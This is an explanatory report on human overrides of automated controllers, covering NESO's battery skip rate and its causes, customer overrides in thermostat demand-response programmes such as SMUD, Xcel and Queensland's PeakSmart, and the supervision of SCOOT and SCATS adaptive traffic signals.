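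Batteries are the most disputed case. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports that their average skip rate fell from 49 percent in the first half of 2025 to 38 percent in the first half of 2026, but was about 44 percent in July of both years. By July 2026, batteries' in-merit volume and skipped volume had both nearly tripled, while the skip rate for large gas plants had fallen from 38 to 26 percent.

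Modo Energy, which analyses the battery market, argues that NESO is skipping a larger share of in-merit battery offers. In *ME BESS GB*, it calculates that NESO took only 5 percent of these offers in August 2026, down from 12 percent a year earlier, even though they were £35 per MWh cheaper than gas. Its *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) adds that batteries offered more than twice as much volume as in the previous summer, but NESO took almost the same amount.

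NESO's own figures imply that it took 55 percent of in-merit battery offers in July. A gap that wide almost certainly comes from the definition of "in merit". NESO counts only the cheapest offers that together meet the need. An analyst could count every offer cheaper than the most expensive one accepted. In the eleven-unit example, this would add units 7 and 8 to the skipped ones, so 4 of 9 units, or 44 percent, would count as skipped. If hundreds of batteries had offered at similar low prices, the difference would be far larger.

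Industry figures from 2023 were higher still. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reported a trade body's estimate that NESO's predecessor had skipped batteries 80 percent of the time between November 2022 and May 2023, costing consumers about £150 million. Modo Energy's figure for early 2023 was 91 percent.

The earlier rate of 91 percent is not comparable with the later rate of about 40 percent, because the 2023 figures cover only batteries and predate the exclusion stages NESO introduced in December 2024. Modo Energy's *Skip rates* says definitions varied and that Modo had used several methods since 2023. Nobody can recalculate the old rates by the current method, because NESO did not keep some of the necessary data before mid-December 2024. The control room did dispatch 425 percent more volume from batteries in early 2025 than in late 2023, though it also had more batteries to choose from.

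Further changes to the method will make later figures hard to compare with today's. *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026) lists four: NESO will use new data on how much energy each battery can deliver, remove units with certain reserve contracts, exclude offers from solar farms, and stop excluding some offers from wind farms. Three of these could lower the rate without any change in the control room. NESO would have to run the old and new methods side by side for some months to separate the effect of the new method from the effect of changes in the control room.

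### What the skips cost

NESO estimates the cost of skips as what it paid for the volume it accepted minus what the in-merit volume would have cost. If the unit numbers in the example were also prices in pounds, the control room would have paid £23 for power available at £15, and the skips would have cost £8.

Using stage 6, the result for 2025 was about £2.9 million a month, or 3.5 percent of the cost of energy balancing in the market. Bids and offers contributed almost equally.

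This is very likely an overestimate, because the calculation treats each five minutes separately and assumes perfect foresight, so it can use the same battery repeatedly. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* reports that limiting batteries to two full cycles a day would reduce the estimate by about 10 percent, and limiting them to one would reduce it by about 25 percent. LCP Delta, the consultancy that helped NESO develop the skip rate, checked the analysis and agreed that it probably overstates the cost.

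The trade body's £150 million would be about £21 million a month if it covers the same seven months as its skip rate. The two estimates use different methods and fuel prices, so the difference between them is not a saving.

Even a perfect control room would not reach a skip rate of zero. NESO puts the lowest achievable average at 21 percent or more, based on limited data. One reason is that plants take time to change their output. If a gas plant's offer is cheap from 17:00 to 17:30 but expensive before and after, an engineer who wants full output for that whole half-hour must start raising the plant before 17:00 and let it come down after 17:30. The whole run may be the cheapest choice, but the volume before 17:00 and after 17:30 counts as out of merit, and cheaper units at those times count as skipped.

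### Why skips happen

NESO spent the second half of 2025 and early 2026 looking for the causes. Workshops and a first look at the data produced 38 hypotheses, and analysts investigated 25 of them. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* gives the results of the work, which ended in April 2026. ("RCA" stands for root-cause analysis.)

The analysts first measured the correlation between each suspected cause and the skip rate. They then ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one quantity improve predictions of another. Finally, they built models to predict skips, then used causal methods that try to distinguish causation from correlation. They examined more than 70 variables, or more than 420 counting earlier values of each, and compared over 8,000 combinations of causal models.

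With so many comparisons, some relationships will appear by chance. If an analyst tested 420 unrelated variables at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 21 would pass. It therefore makes sense that NESO graded causes by the size of their effect:

- weak: a change in the skip rate below 0.5 percent, less than 1 percent of the skipped or out-of-merit volume, or a correlation below 0.3
- moderate: 0.5 to 2 percent, 1 to 5 percent, or 0.3 to 0.7
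- strong: anything above that

The analysts used their judgement when the measures disagreed.

| Impact | Suspected causes |
|---|---|
| Strong | Frequency response; contracted reserve services; the division of units into zones |
| Moderate | SORT's dispatch advice; the Open Balancing Platform; failed communication links; errors in wind forecasts; keeping spare capacity before the peak; replacing the output of wind farms that NESO has turned down |
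| Weak | Individual operators' decisions; difficult system conditions; swings in frequency; errors in demand forecasts; plants' ramp rates |

Two of the strong causes of recorded skips, frequency response and reserve, are mostly measurement errors. The control room does not call on a unit because it is already providing one of these services, but the calculation counts the unit as skipped.

The division into zones causes some skips without anyone making a judgement about a particular unit. NESO sorts units into groups such as North, South, Wind, Battery and Pumped Storage to share out the work and suit the current dispatch software. An engineer who needs 50 megawatts may therefore take the cheapest in the North group while a cheaper battery is available in another. NESO classes this skip as "operational discretion", even though the engineer was only following the grouping.

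SORT's advice had a moderate effect on skips, as did the Open Balancing Platform. Some skips therefore occur when engineers follow the software's recommendations, and a manager who treated every skip as a sign of distrust would blame those engineers for using the software as intended.

In January 2026, NESO rated buying extra reserve as a moderate cause of skips and replacing wind power as a weak one. By April it had reversed both ratings, after causal modelling suggested that the apparent effect of the reserve purchases was probably spurious. An attempt to explain skips using all the variables together was inconclusive.

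### Comparing individual operators

The most direct evidence about people is NESO's anonymised analysis of operators. NESO found only weak relationships with total experience, and moderate ones for individuals with fewer shifts in the data. It warned of "clear limitations" and plans to repeat the analysis with greater precision.

Small samples make comparisons between operators unreliable. Suppose every operator has a true average skip rate of 35 percent, and single shifts typically vary by 12 percentage points either side of it. An average over 100 shifts would typically be off by about 1 point, but an average over four shifts would typically be off by 6. Operators with few shifts would then look unusually good or bad even if everyone worked the same way. They may also have worked unusual shifts, such as quiet nights or holidays, and the people on a shift influence one another's decisions.

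A weak result for individuals also doesn't mean that human judgement has little effect. If all the engineers kept batteries back before the evening peak, comparing them would show no difference, however many skips the habit caused. NESO did find that keeping spare capacity before the peak had a moderate effect, with a clear relationship for some units. The operator analysis does count against the idea that a few stubborn people cause most of the skips.

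### When the cheaper bid costs more

An engineer can sometimes save money by skipping a battery. Power often flows from windy Scotland towards England, and when the lines are full, NESO pays plants on the Scottish side to produce less. If it pays a battery not to discharge, the battery stays full, so its owner can sell the same energy again for a later period and NESO has to pay again. The industry calls this repetitive re-trading. Critchley (2026), in *UK*, explains that for years it mainly involved pumped storage and that it now involves batteries too.

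Suppose it costs £10 per MWh to hold back a battery that can discharge for one hour, and £30 per MWh to turn down a wind farm. The battery comes first in the merit order. But if the line stays full for four hours and the battery's owner sells the same energy again each hour, holding the battery back costs £40. Turning down the wind farm once costs £30 and lets the battery empty, so choosing the cheapest option each hour costs more over the whole evening.

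Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate that re-trading added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025. The estimated cost of energy skips that year was about £35 million. The two figures cover different parts of the market, since the skip rate leaves out units behind congested lines. Still, following the merit order in one part seems to have cost considerably more than departing from it in the other.

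NESO acknowledges that engineers sometimes pass over storage behind a congested line because using it would raise the total cost, and that these decisions are recorded as skips. Engineers handle these cases differently, which leaves storage owners unsure what to expect. NESO has developed a separate skip rate for areas behind congested lines, and in October 2026 it opened a consultation on changing the rules. One shortlisted option would have engineers turn down generators before storage, which would make a decision that now counts as a skip standard procedure.

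NESO says storage owners are responding rationally to their incentives. Prospect, a trade union quoted by Critchley, is more critical of private investors' profits. In either case, the engineer who skips the battery has understood something that the five-minute merit order leaves out.

### Judging an override afterwards

An override rate, like a count of how often people agree with an AI, doesn't show whether they were right. Suppose two engineers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 100. Both have an override rate of 10%, even if one overrode all 50 wrong recommendations and the other overrode none of them.

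| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations left standing | 10 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 60 | 95 |

Engineers A and B both have an override rate of 10 percent. A caught most of the errors but also made some unnecessary overrides. B did no better than someone overriding at random. A manager who saw only the rate could not tell them apart. If the manager told both to halve it, the grid might lose up to 40 useful corrections and gain very little from B.

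A fair reviewer must first establish that the alternative was usable. A cheap battery was not usable if it was empty or already providing frequency response. The reviewer should then judge the decision on what the engineer could have known. NESO's cost estimate assumes perfect foresight, which is acceptable for a yearly total but unfair for judging an engineer's decision on shift.

The comparison also has to cover the whole period the decision affected, as the re-trading example shows, and include risk. The 1,500-megawatt precaution in the California example broke even at about one shortage in 250 evenings. At that rate, it would look wasted on the other 249, and there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no shortage in 250 evenings. It would therefore take years to judge the precaution by outcomes alone. A reviewer would do better to ask how large the forecast error could plausibly have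 been on a given evening and whether the adjustment was proportionate.

Most of this requires records that control rooms often lack. NESO gave a "lack of centralised clarity in dispatch reasoning" as the starting point for a research project on its own dispatch decisions. The researchers treated each instruction as a decision, trained models to predict the instructions, and planned to examine which factors influenced the predictions most. They called this method indirect and judged direct ones impractical because engineers issue so many instructions. Such a model might show that engineers skip batteries more often before the peak, but not whether they doubted the batteries, doubted the software or were sensibly saving energy for later.

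NESO took over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, nearly five a minute, which is too many for engineers to write down a reason for each. But software can automatically record most of what a reviewer needs: the recommendation, the data behind it, the options on screen and the action taken. Engineers would then need to give a reason only when they depart from the recommendation, by choosing from a short list such as "unit unavailable", "wrong input", "saving capacity for later" or "don't trust this result". Reviewers could interview engineers about a small random sample to check that the recorded reasons are accurate, since a busy engineer may simply pick the first item.

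An entry is also more useful if the engineer writes it before the outcome is known. A note such as "expect solar to fall 800 megawatts short by 18:00" is then a prediction that anyone can check, rather than an explanation written after the shortfall.

With such a log, an analyst could rerun the software using the information available at the time, sort the overrides into the categories in the table above, and look for distrust directly. Suppose engineers reject SORT's advice on pumped storage 30 percent of the time because it is often wrong, and an update then halves its errors. If they still reject 30 percent a few months later, and their stated reasons are rarely sound, they are probably relying on an outdated opinion of the software. If they reject less of its advice after the update, the earlier overrides look more like good judgement.

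In January 2026, NESO proposed a new control-room function that would include systems for logging key decisions and the reasons for them. Until it has such records, the skip rate it targets will combine errors, sound judgement and quirks of measurement. NESO cautions that a lower skip rate does not guarantee a lower cost. An engineer with a live skip display and a 30 percent target may also accept the cheap battery now, when keeping it for the peak would have been wiser. NESO's method still counts a battery kept back for later reserve as a skip. At the January forum, one participant suggested buying more reserve in advance instead, much as California later did in its day-ahead market.

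## Planning for customers who override demand response

In demand response, the person who can override the controller is usually a customer at home. A utility can signal 100,000 thermostats at once, but its operators learn of overrides only as demand rises, so they have to forecast both the weather and how many customers will override.

### An event from enrolment to rebound

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) in California runs a fairly typical thermostat programme. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, by Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, reports the programme's results from 2022 to 2025.

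A household enrols by linking its thermostat to the programme. SMUD pays up to $50 for joining and, in most cases, $25 at the end of each summer. In return, SMUD may call up to 15 events between June and September, each lasting up to four hours. More than 30,000 customers take part.

The thermostat or a phone app usually notifies the household of an event. The thermostat may then pre-cool the house by running the air conditioner harder before the event starts. When it starts, the controller raises the setpoint, the temperature the thermostat tries to maintain, by a few degrees. The air conditioner stays off until the house slowly warms to the new setpoint.

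The customer can opt out at any point by turning the thermostat back down. This briefly uses more power than if the event had never happened, because the air conditioner has to cool a house that has warmed up. When the event ends, the remaining houses all start cooling again at once. The industry calls the resulting surge in demand "rebound" or "snapback".

Nobody can meter the electricity a house did not use, so SMUD's evaluators matched each participant with a similar household outside the programme. They calculated the saving for each hour as

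(t₀ − t₁) − (c₀ − c₁),

where t is the participants' demand, c is the matched households' demand, 0 marks comparable days without an event and 1 marks the event. Suppose participants drop from 2.8 kilowatts to 2.3, while their matches rise from 2.8 to 3.0 because the event day is hotter. The saving is then 0.7 kilowatts, although the participants' own demand fell by only 0.5. From 2023 to 2025, SMUD's standard customers saved 0.74 kilowatts on average, about a quarter of what they would otherwise have used.

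### How many customers override

*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) analysed 6,389 connected thermostats in North America during the summer of 2019. A typical event started at about 15:00 and lasted three hours. Customers overrode 12.9 percent of the time, which reduced the expected saving by a percentage of the same order.

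Other estimates vary widely. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), from NRECA, the association of America's rural electric cooperatives, reports a pilot in which 13 percent opted out of summer events and 6 percent opted out of winter events. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, which uses data donated by ecobee thermostat owners, puts the figure at 35 percent. ecobee (2026) reports that participation averaged 73 percent across all event hours in 11 events in 2025, with more than 143,000 devices enrolled.

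These numbers don't all measure the same thing. A customer who opts out ten minutes before the end counts fully in an override rate but hardly affects average participation. Some of the 27 percent missing from ecobee's events may have been thermostats that were offline or switched off, not overridden. ecobee describes its opt-out rates as low, but an operator who had counted on every enrolled device would still have been more than a quarter short.

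*Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, reports that utilities also remove customers who frequently opt out. This makes the remaining group look more willing than the people who originally enrolled. Removing these customers is a reasonable way to run a programme, but the behaviour of those who remain is a poor basis for predicting how new customers will respond.

Discomfort is a leading reason for overrides. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) lists others from earlier research, including the desire to control spending, to choose when to do things at home, and to have autonomy in general. A utility can reduce discomfort by changing the temperature less, but it can do little about customers who dislike having someone else adjust the thermostat.

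### Event length, temperature and pre-cooling

More customers drop out of longer events. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) describes a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, in which up to 30 percent of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10 percent for a three-hour event. Most of that difference could come from the extra time alone. If 10 percent leave over three hours at a steady rate, about 25 percent will have left after eight.

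Some people react much sooner. The same paper uses data from 27,764 thermostats to model how quickly people respond to a setpoint they dislike. On average, those who moved the temperature by 2°F did so after about 30 minutes, and those who moved it by 8°F did so after about 15. An operator should therefore expect the most uncomfortable customers to leave near the start of an event.

Studies disagree about whether outdoor temperature affects overrides. Sarran and her co-authors found that it was one of the main influences, along with event length, previous experience of events and how often people normally adjusted their thermostats. In tests of 63 Californian homes over 54 events between 2023 and 2025, Bourg and colleagues found that opt-outs stayed steady as the weather got hotter. Sarran's finding deserves more weight because her sample is about a hundred times larger.

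The smaller trial gives better data on how the devices responded, because it separated opt-outs from thermostats that never received the signal or rejected it immediately. Rejections fell in hot weather. One brand rejected signals only when the thermostat was not in cooling mode, which is less likely on a hot day. The saving per home also grew with the heat, but shrank above 110°F (43°C), probably because air conditioners had to restart early to hold the higher setpoint. Utilities tend to call emergency events in extreme heat, so a forecast based on ordinary hot days could overestimate the saving when it is needed most.

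Bourg's team also found that opt-outs were slightly more common on pre-cooling days. Participants told interviewers that they felt the later warmth more after a cold start. The team questioned the common claim that pre-cooling makes people less likely to opt out, which earlier utility evaluations had asserted without comparing events with and without pre-cooling. Pre-cooling did help maintain the saving in the third hour, so it may still be worth using, but the trial's 63 homes are too few to settle the matter.

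In spring 2025 the researchers tried a more ambitious scheme that was, in theory, better optimised. They sent a new setpoint every hour to follow electricity prices, and participants received up to seven notifications in one event. No thermostat completed the full set of instructions on any test day, and cooperation was so low that the researchers left the season out of their savings estimates.

### Forecasting the loss

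Suppose an operator expects a three-hour shortage and can call on 100,000 thermostats, each saving 0.8 kilowatts. If everyone stayed in, the saving would be 80 megawatts. But 10 percent opt out at the start, and 8 percent of those remaining leave each hour. After t hours, the saving is

80 × 0.90 × 0.92ᵗ megawatts.

The table compares this with a bad day, when 20 percent of customers opt out at the start and 15 percent of those remaining leave each hour.

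| Time | Expected saving | Saving on a bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Start, after first opt-outs | 72 MW | 64 MW |
| After 1 hour | 66 MW | 54 MW |
| After 2 hours | 61 MW | 46 MW |
| After 3 hours | 56 MW | 39 MW |

If households decided independently, the number leaving at the start would typically vary by only about 95 homes, or less than 0.1 megawatts. The danger is anything that affects them all together, such as exceptional heat or a harshly critical local news story. An operator who needs 56 megawatts at the end of a bad day has to call on about 43 percent more thermostats or find 17 megawatts elsewhere.

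Customers' past behaviour can improve the forecast. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, a study of about 5,000 US households, identifies previous overrides and exposure to earlier events as factors, along with temperature and type of housing. For one event in 2025, SMUD grouped customers by how long they had saved energy in earlier events. Customers whose savings had run out after two hours were placed in a two-hour group.

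The forecast is still too high because it assumes that a house saves 0.8 kilowatts for as long as its owner stays in the event. In SMUD's ordinary four-hour events in 2024, the average saving fell from 1.32 kilowatts in the best hour to 0.34 in the worst. If customers had left at 8 percent an hour for three hours, the saving would have fallen only to about 1.03 kilowatts. Liddell and colleagues give no override rate, so the share of the decline caused by overrides is unknown, but much of it probably came from air conditioners restarting in warm houses whose owners had not overridden the event.

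Under the capacity rules that SMUD wants its programme to meet, a resource has to respond for four hours, and its financial value depends on the reduction in its lowest hour. SMUD therefore staggered some events, starting some homes later so that their strong first hour would offset the decline in homes that had started earlier. In the four-hour events, this raised the reduction in the lowest hour from 0.34 to 0.48 kilowatts per home but lowered the average from 0.70 to 0.54. For 100,000 homes, the utility could count on 14 megawatts more but would save 16 megawatts less on average. In the one 2025 event for which SMUD chose the groups itself, staggering did not raise the reduction in the lowest hour.

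SMUD also tried making overrides more expensive. Some customers agreed to pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events in exchange for slightly cheaper power the rest of the summer. They cut their demand by 0.98 kilowatts on average, about a third more than the others, and roughly twice as much in the fourth hour. But SMUD had mainly recruited households that already used little power on summer afternoons and were likely to gain from the new prices. Liddell and her co-authors recommend a randomised trial to measure the effect of the price itself.

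### Surprised in Texas

On Wednesday 16 June 2021, some people around Houston came home to hot houses or woke up in them. Gizmodo's *Texas power companies are remotely raising temperatures* reports that CenterPoint Energy, which runs the local power lines, had held a demand response test from 14:00 to 17:00. Households did not need to give up cooling that afternoon to prevent a blackout.

CenterPoint said in Click2Houston's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) that Texas law prevented it from offering demand response programmes directly to residential customers. It worked through firms such as EnergyHub, which enrolled households and adjusted their thermostats. Customers could opt out at any time, and EnergyHub said there were usually two to eight events a summer. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram describes a similar EnergyHub programme, in which customers let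 the company adjust their thermostats by up to 4°F for one to four hours in return for entries in a $5,000 sweepstake.

KFYO's *Some Texans' smart thermostats are being raised remotely* describes a Deer Park family whose thermostat came with a home security system. A mother and her daughters were napping when the temperature rose, and the phone alert arrived only afterwards. The family had enrolled and could have overridden the event, but nobody who was awake knew it was happening.

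PolitiFact rejected the suggestion that power companies had taken over thermostats without permission, but reported that some customers did not know what they had signed up for. A low override rate can mean that customers are comfortable or that they don't know they can override. Customers in the second group may leave the programme for good when they find out.

### Locked out in Colorado

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy stopped customers in its AC Rewards programme from overriding its control of their thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers lost control for hours while it was about 90°F (32°C) outside. One customer's thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F, and some people reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

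Customers had received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reports that the rules normally let them override an event but allowed Xcel to lock thermostats in an energy emergency. Newser's *On a hot day utility takes control of thermostats* adds that Xcel blamed an outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. This was the first lockout in the programme's six years, according to WPXI, so customers had had six summers to learn that the override always worked.

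A lockout is technically easy. One of the two thermostat brands in the trial by Bourg and colleagues lets the company running an event stop customers from overriding it, though the researchers left that feature off.

The lockout in Colorado may have saved little power. At 0.8 kilowatts each, 22,000 homes would save 17.6 megawatts. With the override rates in the forecast above, 12.3 megawatts of that would remain after three hours, so a lockout would preserve about 5 megawatts. The real figure could have been higher, since more people might have opted out in that heat. Xcel had to weigh a gain of roughly 5 megawatts against the loss of goodwill in a voluntary programme.

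### Air conditioners without an override in Queensland

In south-east Queensland, customers in the PeakSmart programme cannot override a demand response event. Energex, the company that runs the local network, sends a signal through the power lines to a small receiver fitted to the air conditioner. The signal can cap the unit at 75 or 50 percent of its power, or switch off the compressor, which stops the cooling. Energex's *PeakSmart air conditioner device removal for Life Support customers* puts the number of receivers at over 150,000.

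Energex publishes a log of every event, *PeakSmart events*. From 2012 to 2021, Energex used only the two caps, usually for one to three hours. Since February 2022, it has recorded 11 local uses of the compressor-off mode, excluding tests. The longest lasted seven and a half hours during floods in 2022. Two others lasted six hours each, around Logan Village from 18:00 to midnight on 8 December 2024 and around North Maclean on 22 January 2026.

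4BC's *“Nothing new”: Energex cuts cooling in South East Queensland households* reports that Energex turned off the cooling in more than 8,300 homes across Logan and Ipswich. The locations match those in the log for 8 December 2024. An Energex spokesperson said people would rather lose their air conditioning for a few hours than have an outage. Most people probably would, but Energex had advertised something milder. Its *PeakSmart air conditioning* compares an event to economy mode and says most customers notice little or no change.

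Energex's *PeakSmart Program terms & conditions* (2025) allowed customers to leave the programme but not to opt out of a single event. If a customer's air conditioner was adversely affected, their only remedy was to leave, which meant giving seven days' written notice, paying an installer to remove the receiver and sending it back. This took too long to help someone in a hot house at 20:00 during an event.

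Many of the people affected may never have agreed to demand response. The person who took the cashback could have moved out and left the receiver for the next occupant. Energex's *PeakSmart Builder Congratulations Flyer* told owners of new homes that their builder or developer had already installed a receiver.

The terms advised against joining if anyone in the home needed life-support equipment that was sensitive to temperature. In March 2026, Australia's energy regulator learned that a retailer had misapplied this kind of warning by refusing to register a customer as needing life support because the customer was moving into a home with a PeakSmart unit. Registration gives such customers legal protection. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Registration of life support customers at premises with PeakSmart air conditioning units* (2026), a letter to the industry, called the refusal inconsistent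 with the rules and stated that the unit does not change the duty to register.

Energex has offered to remove demand response units for free from life-support households in areas where it may call events. An electrician can do this in ten minutes or less without entering the house. The programme is closed to new participants, but Energex still controls the existing units.

PeakSmart has also helped in a real shortage. On 22 January 2024, extreme heat and cloud over Brisbane's rooftop solar panels pushed Queensland's demand to a record. Spare generation fell as low as 425 megawatts, and the University of Queensland's *New study highlights reserve uncertainties during peak demand events in the NEM* says it might have fallen lower without PeakSmart and some unplanned local outages. The programme cut air-conditioning demand by up to 280 megawatts, according to WattClarity's *A case study into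 reserve uncertainty during peak demand events*. Energex's log shows it did this by capping units at 50 percent for two and a half hours, without switching any compressors off.

### Whether customers should always have an override

One reason to guarantee an override is that households know things the utility doesn't, such as that a baby is asleep upstairs or that someone has just come home from hospital. An override lets them act on that information immediately. It also makes their consent more meaningful, especially when a former owner or a builder enrolled the home. Overrides make the saving smaller and less certain, but an operator can forecast it and partly offset the loss by enrolling more homes.

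That last argument is weaker when the shortage is local. If one substation is overloaded, only customers connected to it can help, so there may be no one to replace those who opt out. If too many do, the whole district could lose power, including power for lights, fans and medical equipment. On this reasoning, an enforced limit on air conditioners is a milder emergency measure than automatic load shedding, which also gives customers no override and cuts off all their power.

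An operator can enforce a limit without switching the cooling off. A 50 percent cap leaves some cooling, as does a thermostat locked at 78°F if the air conditioner can keep up, whereas switching off the compressor for six hours leaves none during that time. A reasonable compromise would reserve compulsory control for declared emergencies, use a cap before a complete switch-off, set a maximum duration, and exclude homes where heat is a medical danger. The utility would have to check which homes are excluded whenever someone moved, since the receiver stays with the building.

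Britain requires new electric car chargers sold for homes and workplaces to let owners override demand response events. The requirement comes from regulations passed in 2021, most of which took effect in June 2022. The chargers come with default charging hours that avoid weekday mornings and evenings, when demand is high, but owners can change those hours or charge immediately. The charger also waits for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before it responds to a schedule or price. This delay, which owners can also override, prevents thousands of cars from starting together, much as staggering would soften the rebound from thermostats.

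Delaying a car's charge usually doesn't inconvenience the driver, but an override is needed because the driver may have an early flight or a trip to hospital that only they know about. Most people will leave a convenient default alone, so the grid still gets most of the benefit of delayed charging even if the few with urgent plans charge right away.

Some Australian states require new rooftop solar systems to have an emergency control that the owner can't override. On mild, sunny days, solar panels can supply so much of a region's demand that too little demand is left for the power stations that keep the grid stable. South Australia has required new systems to allow remote disconnection in an emergency since September 2020, and the authorities first used this power in March 2021. Victoria has required a similar control on new systems since October 2024.

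Cutting off a household's solar exports without allowing an override is easier to defend than switching off its air conditioner. The house keeps its electricity supply, and the owner mainly loses income. A household that would have exported 5 kilowatts for an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour loses 50 cents. Nobody gets dangerously hot, and owners are unlikely to have a private reason to need those exports urgently. If enough owners could opt out, the operator might have to disconnect whole districts to stop their solar output.

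Some devices may fail to respond even when customers can't override the signal. In the trial by Bourg and colleagues, some thermostats never received the signal, generally because they had lost their Wi-Fi connection. An operator planning an emergency cut-off still has to test how many devices respond to it.

### Data centres that slow down on request

A data centre can offer a large reduction through one agreement, and its customers can state in advance which jobs can be delayed. In May 2025, Emerald AI tested this in Phoenix, Arizona, on a cluster of 256 graphics processors running AI jobs. When demand on the local grid was high, its software reduced the cluster's power by 25 percent over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. It then restored full power without exceeding the original level, avoiding the kind of rebound that thermostats produce.

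The software did this by slowing or pausing jobs according to labels that showed how much delay was allowed for each. The label might allow a large slowdown for a long training run and none for a service answering users. Customers in effect made their override decisions before the event, so the operator knew roughly how much power was available to cut.

The trial was small, since its type of processor draws up to about 0.4 kilowatts, or roughly 100 kilowatts for the whole cluster, not counting the rest of the servers. A 25 percent cut in that power is about what 35 homes in Sacramento save. A large data centre could offer hundreds of times more, but customers with commercial deadlines might label most of their work as urgent. An operator would need to see how customers label their work on an ordinary working day before counting on the same 25 percent.

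## Supervising, adjusting and switching off adaptive traffic signals

A city can switch off its adaptive signals for a day, run fixed timings instead, and compare the traffic with a day when they were on. Grid companies can rarely test their dispatch software this way, because a bad result could be a blackout. Traffic signals therefore provide unusually direct evidence on whether people are right to override an automated controller.

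### How SCOOT and SCATS set the lights

Three numbers define signal timing. The cycle length is the time a junction takes to give every movement a turn. The split divides that time among the movements. The offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next. If two junctions are 400 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 kilometres an hour, an offset of 29 seconds means the second light turns green just as drivers from the first arrive.

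Offsets often require a compromise between the two directions of travel. Drivers coming the other way need the first junction to turn green 29 seconds after the second, which is 58 seconds after it last turned green. A 58-second cycle would suit both directions, but with a 90-second cycle and 45 seconds of green, drivers coming back would meet a red light.

In the early 1970s, engineers tried storing several timing plans and letting software pick one to match the traffic. *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (National Academies, 2010), a survey of agencies that run adaptive signals, reports that the results were disappointing because traffic could change again before the new plan had taken over, and because each switch disrupted the flow. British and Australian engineers responded with SCOOT and SCATS, which adjust the timings in small steps. Each accounted for about a third of the systems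 in the survey.

SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique) normally uses detectors well upstream of the stop line to predict when the detected cars will arrive and how long the queue will be. A few seconds before each change of lights, it works out whether changing up to four seconds earlier or later would better balance the load on the approaches. Once a cycle, it tests moving the junction's offset by up to four seconds and keeps the value that gives the lowest weighted total of delays and stops on nearby roads. Every few minutes, it reviews the cycle length for a whole group of junctions and lengthens it if the busiest junction is using more than about 90 percent of its capacity.

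SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System) has its detectors at the stop line and measures how well traffic used the last green. For each lane it calculates a degree of saturation,

DS = [g − (T − n × t)] ÷ g,

where g is the length of the green, T the time during green when no car was over the detector, n the number of cars that crossed, and t the unavoidable gap per car when traffic is flowing at its maximum rate. Suppose a green lasts 40 seconds, 15 cars cross, the detector is empty for 25 seconds, and t is 1 second. Ten of those empty seconds were wasted, so DS is 30 ÷ 40, or 75 percent.

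SCATS adjusts the cycle length to keep the busiest lane at around 90 percent saturation, and adjusts the splits to even out saturation across the competing approaches. It picks offsets from a set that engineers stored. The controller at each junction can also end a green early when no more cars are arriving.

The formula depends on accurate detectors. A dead detector records no cars and an empty lane, so T equals g and DS is zero. A detector stuck in the "occupied" position gives a T of zero and a DS of 100 percent, even when there is little traffic. Both systems have ways to recognise a faulty detector and fall back on stored values, but they lose some of their ability to adapt each time they do.

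### Limits, locks and fixed timings

Engineers limit the optimiser by setting the shortest and longest green for each movement, the shortest and longest cycle, and which junctions share a cycle. The minimum times must let a pedestrian who has started to cross reach the other side. Engineers can also weight one road more heavily than another. Whatever timings the optimiser chooses, the conflict monitor in the cabinet still blocks simultaneous greens for movements that cross.

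Adjusting signal timings in small steps keeps traffic stable but makes the system slow to respond to a sudden change. SCATS normally changes the cycle length by no more than about six seconds at a time, so going from 90 seconds to 150 takes ten cycles, or roughly 20 minutes. An operator who knows that a football match is about to end can do better by acting in advance.

The simplest way is to lock a plan, or just the cycle, split or offset, for the evening. A lock should have an end time. Otherwise someone may forget to remove it, as the analyst at MISO forgot to restart the state estimator, and the junction will still be running the stadium timings in the next morning's rush.

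Changing a weight has a longer-lasting and less predictable effect. If an engineer gives the main road more weight in SCOOT, every later decision shifts slightly in that road's favour, and the queue on a side street may not become a problem until a later month. Engineers need to know the system well to change weights with any confidence.

An operator can also return a junction, or a whole group, to fixed timings. Most systems do this automatically if the central computer becomes unavailable. But fixed plans go out of date, and an agency with adaptive control has less reason to maintain them. If an agency installed its adaptive system eight years ago and hasn't revised the fixed plans since, switching the system off will be a poor remedy even when the operator is right that something is wrong.

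### What agencies say about running them

The National Academies' survey is old, but it has more questions about daily operation than later surveys. Forty-five agencies responded, 34 of them in North America. Seventy-nine percent were satisfied with their systems, and 73 percent would install the same system again. The figures for how many were very satisfied differ between the report's text and its chart.

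Users described adaptive control as a tool that skilled engineers have to supervise. Many agencies had bought it partly to avoid revising timing plans by hand, and it did save them some of that work. But according to the National Academies, they also needed more engineers and fewer maintenance technicians, and often hadn't realised this when they bought the system. Most were short of staff and had no money for thorough training. The National Academies say one of the biggest myths about adaptive signals is that they can adjust themselves forever without fine-tuning.

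Some engineers also complained that the system was a "black box" whose behaviour they found hard to explain, which is a practical problem for anyone who takes calls from drivers asking why a light stayed red.

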